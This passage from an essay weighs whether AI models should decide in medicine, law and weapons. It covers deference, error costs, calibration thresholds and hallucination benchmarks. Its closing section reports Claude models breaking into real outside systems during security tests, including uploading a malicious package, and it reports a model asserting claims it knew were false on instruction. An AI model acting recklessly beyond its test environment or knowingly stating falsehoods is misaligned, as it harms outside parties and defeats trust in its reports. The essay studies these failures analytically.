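People who think a decision-maker needs understanding can reply that a system without beliefs has no judgment to defer to. The philosopher Rico Hauswald discussed this objection in 2025. As Mizrahi (2025) sets it out in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, the argument is that an epistemic authority must know or understand far more about a subject than a novice does, which requires beliefs. Language models have none, so they can't be authorities. Yet Hauswald observed that people relate to these models in a way that closely resembles how novices relate to experts. We must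 then either deny that the models are authorities, credit them with beliefs, or change the definition of authority.

Hauswald redefined deference to a model as treating its outputs as signs that certain claims are true, signs strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs qualify if they are reliably related to whether the claims are true. Suppose a model labels some photographs of moles as melanoma, and nearly all of them do show melanoma. A patient then has good reason to believe the label, whatever is going on inside the model.

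Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings reliably indicate a tree's age, so they would count as an authority on it, and Bell thinks this reduces authority to mere reliability. Supporters of measured performance can accept this. A forester who wants to know a tree's age should trust the rings over a guess, and it hardly matters whether anyone calls the rings an authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, similarly argue that AI can be a potential source of epistemic authority without being an expert.

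Tree rings bear on very few questions, whereas a language model will answer almost anything in the same fluent prose, including questions on which it is unreliable. Hauswald's test can therefore certify a model only one subject at a time. A good record on moles, for example, would not show whether the model's advice on chest pain is reliable.

Mizrahi rejects Hauswald's conclusion because models produce bullshit in Frankfurt's sense and nobody can hold them accountable. The bullshit objection counts against Hauswald's account only if bullshitting makes the models' outputs unreliable, which researchers can test. The accountability objection bears on decision authority, which his account does not establish. To establish it, supporters of performance-based authority have to claim, as Raz does, that people are entitled to follow whatever helps them act best. People who think a defendant is owed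 a judge who can be held accountable will reject that claim.

### Counting harm as well as errors

The illustration so far has treated all errors as equally harmful. Keren points out that the shares argument depends on a similar assumption, since it fails if one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose that in the same 1,000 cases the model's errors do twice as much harm on average as the person's. The model's 30 errors then do 60 units of harm and the person's 50 errors do 50, so the person is the better choice. This is true whenever the model's average error does more than about 1.67 times as much harm as the person's (50 divided by 30). A single error can be enough to change the result, since the model's total is again 60 if 29 of its errors do one unit of harm each and the other does 31.

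The mix of cases matters as much as the harm. Suppose the 1,000 cases consist of 900 routine ones and 100 unusual ones, and the errors fall like this:

| Who decides | Errors in 900 routine cases | Errors in 100 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Person | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model for routine cases, person for unusual ones | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Suppose a model makes fewer errors than a person overall but twice as many on unusual cases. A specialist clinic that sees only unusual cases would do better with the person. Where cases are mixed, giving the unusual ones to the person and the rest to the model would produce fewer errors than giving either of them all the work, provided that someone can tell in advance which cases are unusual. People who think authority should follow measured performance therefore have no reason to give a model a whole job merely because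 its average is better.

Giving authority to whoever performs best also requires deciding how bad each kind of error is, which measurement can't settle. A test can count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, but it can't determine how many acquittals of guilty people are as bad as the conviction of one innocent person. Somebody has to set that rate before anyone can say which judge performed better, and people who agree on the counts may still disagree about the rate.

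### Short tests, rare disasters and new cases

Critics often complain that the tests used to score models differ from real work. Topol shares some of this worry despite his enthusiasm. He describes a study with 150 case scenarios and patient actors in which an AI system outperformed specialist clinicians on 30 of 32 tasks, but cautions that the study doesn't represent real practice. He also thinks language models are not yet ready for broad medical use. Wachter, in an interview for Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), calls the rapid rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" and recalls how badly the industry handled electronic health records.

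Supporters can answer that this is a reason to test models in real work. A hospital can let a model make recommendations while people decide, then compare both with what happened to the patients. Utah's acne pilot does part of this with its first 100 patients. The comparison should measure doctors' errors too, because hospitals may not know doctors' error rates well. Topol says the medical community tends to minimize its errors.

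A trial of 100 patients can detect only fairly common failures. If a system made a serious mistake in 3% of cases, the trial would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none. The legal scholar Michelle Mello described a related problem to Wachter, who repeats it in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026). In her scenario, a physician has learned to trust an AI that was right the last 20 times, then gets sued when it goes badly wrong. Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of producing them.

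To be 95% confident that a catastrophic error happens in fewer than one decision in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 comparable decisions without such an error. A national cancer screening programme can collect that many, but an army deciding whether to launch missiles can't. Human commanders have no such record either, so a supporter of measured performance might conclude that neither has been shown to be safer. A more cautious supporter would say that authority should depend on measured performance, so a model without a record should have none. On weapons, this position reaches the same conclusion as the view that systems without understanding should not decide, except that new evidence could change it.

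Even a long record may not predict how a model will perform later. Developers replace models often, and the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. Patients change too, as they did when COVID-19 arrived. Supporters can respond by limiting a model's authority to the version and the kinds of case tested, much as Lange would have users not defer to a system outside its validated domain. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, so a drop in the model's performance counts against it only if it is larger than theirs.

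In practice, a new case may look familiar. A model that doesn't detect the difference will answer as firmly as before, and nobody will think to send the case to a person. Supporters therefore have their own reason to care about confident error, even though they don't treat it as a bar to giving a model authority. In the illustration, a model that answered "I don't know" in the 100 unusual cases and passed them to a person would reduce the total from 30 errors to 20.

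## The view that the kind of error calls for limits

A model can pass the 100 unusual cases to a person only if it can identify them as unusual. People who hold the middle view, that the kind of error can justify limits, doubt that current models do this reliably. They would let a model earn authority one task at a time, with limits that depend on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could catch it in time.

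### Checks built for human mistakes

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders begin with the precautions institutions already take against human error. Casinos rotate their dealers because people who do the same task for too long make mistakes. Surgical teams write on the limb they will operate on and count their instruments afterwards. These precautions work because human mistakes follow patterns. People make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, and more often when they are tired. Someone who makes one mistake in calculus will probably make others, and will often admit they don't know the subject.

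Schneier and Sanders argue that language models do not follow these patterns. A model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and its answers sound equally confident in both cases. They think this weirdness sets models apart from people more than the number or severity of the errors does.

The pattern of errors could matter as much as the error rate. Suppose a reviewer has time to recheck 100 of every 1,000 decisions and finds every error in the ones she rechecks. A person makes 50 errors, 40 of them in 100 cases that everyone recognises as hard, so the reviewer rechecks those cases and 10 errors remain. A model makes only 30 errors, but they are spread evenly, so rechecking any 100 cases catches about three and leaves about 27.

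| Who decides | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, errors clustered | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Model, errors scattered | 30 | 3 | 27 |

The model makes fewer errors, but more than twice as many go uncorrected. Supporters of measured performance can accept this and reply that hospitals should measure the whole procedure, including the checks. They would be right, but tests usually score only the model.

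Whether model errors are this scattered is an empirical question, but the argument doesn't require them to be. If a model's errors cluster somewhere nobody would think to look, the reviewer will still recheck the wrong 100 cases.

Schneier and Sanders suggest two remedies. Developers could train models to make more human-like mistakes, for example by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. Users could also adopt checks that no person would put up with, such as asking the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers. But repetition helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and a model that has learned the wrong dose will tend to repeat it. Schneier and Sanders also concede that models share some of their oddities with people, who give different answers when a pollster rewords a question. But people who make random, incomprehensible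 mistakes are rare, and organisations tend not to put them in charge of decisions. They would likewise confine models to uses that suit their actual abilities.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat predictable failure as a separate requirement. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, applied the idea to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave the models customer-service tasks and more open-ended assistant tasks, then asked each model how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the open-ended ones, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that more autonomous systems should meet stricter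 requirements. A system that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts without that review.

### Deference with exceptions

Lange asks what an individual user should do with the output of a system that is usually more accurate than they are. Philosophers had already raised several objections to deferring fully to human experts, and Lange thinks three of them are more serious with machines.

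An expert may overlook something a layperson knows. When a system has an impressive record and its reasoning is hidden, users may assume it has already considered what they know, and so never mention it. Deference can also trap people in a community with bad authorities. Members can sometimes spot a human authority's bias or incoherence, but a system that also selects what they read can shape the beliefs they would use to judge it, and it shows none of the hesitation that might alert them. Finally, full deference requires users to set aside their own reasons, so a doctor who defers to a system that gives only a verdict has no grounds for the diagnosis.

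The last objection applies better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, because a chatbot will give reasons for its answers. But Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that those reasons can sound plausible even when the model reached its answer in some other way.

Lange's alternative is to treat the output as one reason among the user's others, with a lot of weight if the system has proved reliable. By default the user still defers. Suppose that a system for reading adults' chest X-rays tells a family doctor that a patient has no pneumonia. On Lange's account, the doctor should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

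1. The question lies outside the domain in which testers validated the system, for example because the patient is a child.
2. Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, as when the hospital finds that it misreads images from one of its scanners.
3. A comparably reliable source disagrees, such as a radiologist who sees an infection.
4. The doctor has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as an old operation that scarred the lung.

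This is closer to full deference than the phrase "one reason among others" suggests, because a doctor who finds none of these conditions follows the system. The track-record argument already allows for the fourth condition. Lange mainly adds a continuing duty to watch for the other three, which gives an argument based on accuracy alone for human oversight. If the system's authority lapses under certain conditions, someone has to be able to notice them. That person also has to stay in practice, since a specialist who always defers may lose the skill needed to challenge the system.

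Lange thinks few current AI systems will easily meet the standard. Narrow medical imaging systems come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have a way to question odd results. A general-purpose chatbot does worse because nobody has validated it for most of the questions people ask it.

### How sure is sure enough

None of the four conditions mentions how bad a mistake would be. A short calculation brings this in. Let a right answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost *L*, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, acting on it is worth, on average,

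*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

This is greater than zero when *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*, so the model should act only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. With *L* = 9 it is 90%, and with *L* = 99 it is 99%. The 75% threshold that Kalai and colleagues calculated corresponds to *L* = 3. Researchers also use the formula to score and train models.

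Medicine has an older version of the formula above, which comes from Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. As *The threshold model revisited* describes it, a doctor who suspects a disease should treat it once its probability passes the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that point as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas are the same when *B* is 1 and *H* is *L*.

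Checking affects the threshold by changing *L*. If a pharmacist catches two out of three wrong doses before they reach a patient, and a caught error does no harm, the average harm from an error falls from 9 to 3 and the threshold from 90% to 75%. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, similarly base the penalty on the consequences of an error and the effort needed to verify the answer. They suggest a penalty of 100 for medical diagnosis and 1 for homework help, which gives thresholds of about 99% and 50%.

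However, doing nothing usually has a downside too. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty *C* for declining a question that has an answer, since the user then has to seek help elsewhere. This lowers the threshold to (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*), which is 70% when *L* is 9 and *C* is 2.

In an emergency, declining means that someone else decides. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time takes over, and her errors do as much harm as the model's. Handing her the case is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average. *C* is therefore 1, and the threshold is 80%, the same as her accuracy. The threshold equals her accuracy whatever the value of *L*. When somebody has to decide at once and all errors do equal harm, the size of the stakes doesn't matter, and the case should go to whoever is more likely to be right about it, as supporters of measured performance say. High stakes justify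 demanding more of a model than of a person only if there is a safer third option, such as waiting or ordering another test, or if the model's errors do more harm or are harder to catch.

### Why the threshold needs calibration

The rule works only if *p* is the true chance of being right. Suppose that *L* is 9 and a model reports 95% confidence in each of a group of answers. This is above the 90% threshold, so it acts. If 95% of the answers are right, it gains 0.5 per case on average (0.95 minus 0.05 times 9). If only 70% are right, it loses 2.0 per case (0.7 minus 0.3 times 9). A model that was also right 70% of the time but reported 70% confidence would have declined to act and lost nothing.

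Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, but the models almost never declined to answer, even with penalties of up to 100 points. The researchers then declined on each model's behalf whenever its stated confidence was too low to justify the risk. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because the models had stated high confidence in many wrong answers.

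An institution can correct for a model's overconfidence if its records show that the model is right only 70% of the time when it states 95% confidence. But the correction may not carry over to new kinds of question. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) corrected the confidence of small open models on one set of trivia questions, then used the corrected confidence to decide which questions they should answer in another set. At a 75% threshold, this did worse than instructing the models to reply with an answer or "I abstain".

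More capable models weigh stakes better, but unevenly. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, deployment decisions and let them look at safety evidence before deciding. They looked much more often when a problem would be severe. Raising the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they looked by at most 21 percentage points, although the likelihood of harm should matter as much as its size. Holders of the middle view therefore have good reason to set the threshold in the surrounding software and rules rather than leave it to the model.

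### Uneven ability within a domain

A rule that lets models handle one medical task and not another assumes that a model's ability is fairly even within each task. Critics can point to triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. A single rule for triage would either let the tool assess ketoacidosis, which it underrated, or stop it from assessing stroke, which it recognised.

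Newer models have also been uneven. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory questions in which ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4.7% of its responses overall but in 8% of the high-risk ones. For Grok 4.1 the figures were 13.3% and 22%.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) compares a model to a bridge whose pylons are the things the model knows. Suppose the gaps between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap beneath them over the whole crossing is 6.8 metres. Someone who considers 6 metres the limit should therefore stay off the bridge, even though the average gap looks safe, unless they can see the pylons and so use only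 the short spans.

Limits by domain are crude rules for people who can't tell which questions a model will answer reliably. Some patients will miss good advice because of them, but a finer rule needs a signal that separates the safe questions from the dangerous ones. A well-calibrated model that also gave its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones would provide that signal, and regulators could then set limits case by case. The results on open-ended tasks from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that models do not yet provide it everywhere. Making errors much rarer would also help, because a model could then be safe enough to use without the signal, even if its errors were still unevenly spread.

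### What lay users can't check

Lange's conditions suit a doctor better than a patient at home. The patient doesn't know which questions testers validated the system on, isn't told about its recurring errors, and may have no comparable authority to ask. Telling the patient to defer unless there is reason not to is therefore, in practice, the same as telling them to defer.

People do not seem to make up for this with general caution. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. It also cites a study of users in India who often treated AI judgments as correct and safe whatever the stakes. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, Lange (2026) asks whether therapy patients can keep their deference to a chatbot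 in proportion to its reliability, since people who talk to one for a long time tend to treat it as a person.

Patients can't assess a surgeon's technique either, so they rely on licensing boards and hospitals. Holders of the middle view can say AI needs an equivalent. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose that models pass agreed tests of competence in each domain before wide deployment, under expert supervision. A model should also be able to show what evidence it used and what would overturn its conclusion. Verifiable credentials would identify the developer and model version. The public would help decide what level of error rules out autonomous use in fields like medicine and law.

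They acknowledge that some of these measures could backfire. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Records of who made what could also help governments or companies spy on people.

Building limits into the product requires the least of lay users. Patients in Utah's acne pilot don't need to judge when to distrust the system, because it can prescribe only preapproved treatments.

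### Limits that outlast their reasons

A limit written for the models of 2025 may still apply to those of 2030, and if the later models are better than the people who decide instead, patients will be worse off for the delay. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, would choose an AI "in a second" if it were demonstrably better than a human at diagnosing cancer from a test. He expects the best AI eventually to surpass even teams of humans and machines at such factual tasks, as has happened in chess. But he would leave questions about the right thing to do to people, and he counts justice among them. His limit on diagnosis is therefore temporary, while his limit on judging looks permanent and has less to do with the kind of errors models make than with the view that some decisions should not be made by machines at all.

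Legislators can reduce the danger by writing limits that end when a model meets set conditions, or on a set date. A rule might require a doctor to approve each dose until a system has shown, on a stated number of comparable cases, that its confidence matches its accuracy. Regulators could also widen a model's authority in steps, starting with small decisions.

Success with small decisions may not carry over to large ones, though. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that four frontier models became more averse to risk as the sums in a gamble grew. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, around $10, and roughly 15% at $10 million. A fund manager who tested such a model on a small account would not learn how it would run the whole portfolio, even if the extra caution may be welcome at higher stakes.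 Evidence for lifting a limit should therefore come from decisions as serious as the ones the model would take over, and a person should approve each of them until the limit is lifted.

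## How often current models state falsehoods with confidence

Hallucination figures published in 2026 range from 4% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and what they counted, so anyone using such a figure to limit a model's authority needs to know which questions produced it.

### Hard questions answered from memory

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of how models respond when they may not know the answer. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. In one question,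 the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as wrong, while a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a table counts as an abstention.

The model has no web search or documents. Its instructions say to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A wrong answer is therefore a confident error in a fairly strong sense. The exception is a hedged guess. The grader, another language model, counts a reply as an abstention only if it contains no answer, so it marks an incorrect guess as wrong even if the model hedged.

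Artificial Analysis reports each model's accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, 20 wrongly and 5 partially, and abstains on the other 25. Its accuracy is 50%. Its net score is 30, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it did not get right. People easily misread that rate as the share of all responses that are false, which here is 20%.

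In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. The new version has 3,000 questions, and most models score lower on it because the questions are harder (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that the net scores of 86 models on the public questions differed from those on the private ones by only 0.2 points on average. Models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions during training.

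Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has the highest accuracy on the new version, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between these figures is the share of wrong answers, 12%. Of the 21% of questions that Fable 5.2 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 57% (12 divided by 21), rather than abstaining or answering partially. This is its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

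The table compares this result with those of three models from 2025, which took the older, easier version. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores in the same way.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
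| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |

Opus 4.1 had the best net score of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers, even on harder questions, but its hallucination rate is no lower. The improvement seems to come from greater knowledge, with little sign that the model is more likely to decline to answer when it lacks that knowledge. The comparison is loose, since removing easy questions leaves those that models tend to get wrong. But *Behold Mythos!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported a similar pattern for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which led on accuracy in June 2026 but ranked 15th at avoiding hallucination.

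A low hallucination rate isn't enough either. Haiku 4.5's rate was less than half of Fable 5.2's, but it answered so few questions correctly that it still gave more wrong answers than right ones. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the new version, at 8%.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, at about 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable 5.2's share, but they also gave fewer right answers. Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores, at three different settings. The lowest of these is 64, so Argon can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

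Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Argon got 60% right, and so about 1.6% wrong. If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts *L*, then over 100 questions Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 12*L* and Argon scores 60 − 1.6*L*. Fable 5.2 scores higher as long as *L* is below about 1.8. If *L* is 9, Argon scores about 46 and Fable 5.2 scores about −29, which is worse than never answering. In principle Fable 5.2 could abstain more often if someone told it about the heavier penalty, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested hardly changed their behaviour when the penalty rose.

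These results don't measure how often the models are wrong on everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis chooses questions that are hard for models and withholds the search tools that many products provide. An overall score is also a poor guide to performance in any one field. In 2025, the top models in the six domains came from three different companies. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, those mistakes could account for a sixth of Fable 5.2's apparent errors.

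### Documents, search and professional work

AI companies run their own hallucination tests before a release and publish results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for factual questions, factual questions in several languages, questions with false premises, and false statements about the model's input. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the model answered 70.8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 12.1% of questions on a multilingual test incorrectly.

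Later system cards don't show a steady decline in hallucination. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6. But it found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory, so the newer model gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score fell slightly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

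Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert claims it knew were false when a developer instructed it to and it judged the harm to be low. Better calibration would not prevent these falsehoods, because the model already knows the claims are false. Each developer chooses its own tests, so system cards are more useful for tracking one company's models over time than for comparing companies.

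When a model works from documents, graders can check what it writes against them. In Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test run by Artificial Analysis, models complete 120 private tasks, and work that meets every other criterion still scores zero if it contains a material hallucination. MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long medical records, and an answer passes only if most of a three-judge panel finds it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. This strictness suits professional work, where one invented clause can ruin a contract. But a model can also fail these tests by leaving something out, so their failure rates aren't hallucination rates.

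Web search should reduce errors when a page states the answer, but it may do little for harder questions. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. In a small preliminary experiment, they let some models search the web, and the estimates got worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error rose by 140% and Gemini 3 Pro's by 77%. GPT-5.2, the weakest without search, seemed to improve, though on too few questions to be sure. The researchers had deliberately chosen statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources, so a search could easily return a figure for a slightly different group of people.

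In professional work, models also make errors that no test of short questions would find, because a report can make a poor recommendation even when every fact in it is true. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and is therefore reserved for approved organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific tasks. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic called the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. It also brought in literature that was only superficially relevant.

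### Routine medical questions and things that do not exist

Hallucination rates in medicine depend heavily on whether the question contains a mistake. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* (Jiang, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested five chatbots, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 24 routine questions about symptoms, treatment and recovery. The researchers used the public websites with default settings in April 2026, as a patient would. Two gastroenterologists rated the 120 responses without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled disagreements.

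Sixteen of the 120 responses (13.3%) contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined broadly, to include unsupported certainty as well as invented claims. Seven responses posed some risk to a patient's safety, and the doctors rated the risk as low in all seven. This is somewhat reassuring, but 120 responses, like the first 100 patients in Utah's acne pilot, are too few to rule out rare, serious errors, and they all came from the same 24 questions. A serious error rate of 2.5% could have gone undetected, and a service answering a million questions at that rate would make 25,000 serious errors.

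In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) tested the opposite situation. They wrote 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that does not exist, such as an invented brand of bracket or a fictitious way of measuring the skull. They did not need expert opinion to judge the answers to those 45, because any detailed account of an invented item has to be false. Five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, answered every question without web access.

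Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination. But the two orthodontists classified only 65 (13.0%) as containing something that could change a treatment decision, such as a confident description of a treatment protocol that does not exist. Unverified citations made up much of the rest. In 78 responses, the only fault was a citation that the researchers couldn't check because a database request failed. If those 78 are not counted as hallucinations, the overall figure falls to 74.2%.

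In the audit, how often a model hallucinated was a poor guide to clinical risk on these questions. The five models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% for hallucinations of any kind, but only from 10% to 16% for clinically consequential ones, where the researchers could not reliably separate any two models. Citation habits explain much of the difference in overall rates. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per response, nearly half of which the researchers could not find in the databases, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, about a sixth of which they could not find. A hospital that chose between these models by overall hallucination rate would largely be choosing the one that gives fewer and better citations.

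False premises affected the error rate much more than the choice of model did. Clinically consequential errors appeared in 26.7% of responses to questions with a planted falsehood and in 1.8% of responses to other questions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, which allowed a response to be counted as inventing a protocol only if the question contained an invented element. The true rate on ordinary questions could therefore be higher than 1.8%.

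Patients and doctors sometimes misremember a drug's name or ask about a treatment that doesn't exist. If one question in 20 contained such a mistake, the audit's rates would imply clinically consequential errors in about 3% of responses. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a misremembered drug name may mislead a model less often than a carefully invented one. But someone deciding how far to trust a chatbot could estimate the proportion from a sample of real questions, and would learn more from that than from another general benchmark.

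Allaf and Ozcan decided for themselves which errors were clinically consequential, and no clinician acted on any of the answers. Hallucinations overall were at least twice as common as consequential ones under all six definitions of clinical consequence that they tried. The models also tended to get the same questions wrong. This too is partly a product of the scoring rules, but it suggests that asking a second model would be a weaker check than it seems.

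### How sure models are of their own answers

Users can ask a model how sure it is of an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found a bias in how models reply. They inserted one of the four options from a multiple-choice question into a conversation, either as the model's own answer or as the user's suggestion, and then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

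The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence, but it varied a good deal between models. When the researchers asked for confidence as a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B's rose by only 1.5 points, while Qwen3 30B's rose by 35. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining, so developers could apply the remedy cheaply.

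This matters for products that ask a model to check its own work before acting. But the researchers supplied the answers, using all four options for each question, including ones the model would never have chosen. The result therefore concerns how models treat text that appears in their own turn. The effect could be larger or smaller for answers a model has worked out itself. The six models were fairly small and openly available, and none was a leading system of late 2026.

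Hobor and colleagues tested larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still found severe overconfidence. Each model made 400 estimates and gave a range for each that was supposed to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. More capable models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with about 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

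Some of the errors ran in one direction. On percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Such regular overconfidence can be partly corrected. Hobor and colleagues used some of the questions to measure how far the models' ranges fell short, then widened the ranges on the remaining questions to match. Most of the corrected ranges contained the truth close to 95% of the time, but wider ranges are less useful to a doctor.

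Many current models can spend longer reasoning before they answer, and researchers disagree about how this affects confidence. Hobor and colleagues cite work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident, because accuracy fell sharply while confidence stayed high. In their own experiment, more reasoning produced slightly wider ranges but did not consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Fable 5.2's results on AA-Omniscience changed little between its "high" and "max" settings. Accuracy rose from 77% to 79% and the share of wrong answers fell from 13% to 12%, which leaves the hallucination rate at about 57% in both cases. So a user can't assume that an answer deserves more trust because the model reasoned for longer, but there is no good evidence that longer reasoning generally makes current models more overconfident.

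Most calibration papers test models that are older or smaller than those people now use. One reason is that companies that offer a model only as an online service often don't reveal its internal probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues found better calibration in recent models, so these papers probably make current models look worse calibrated than they are.

### Acting on a false belief

All these tests end when the model answers. A model working as an agent runs programs and uses websites by itself, so it can act on an error and do harm before anyone reads what it wrote.

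Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the environment was real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

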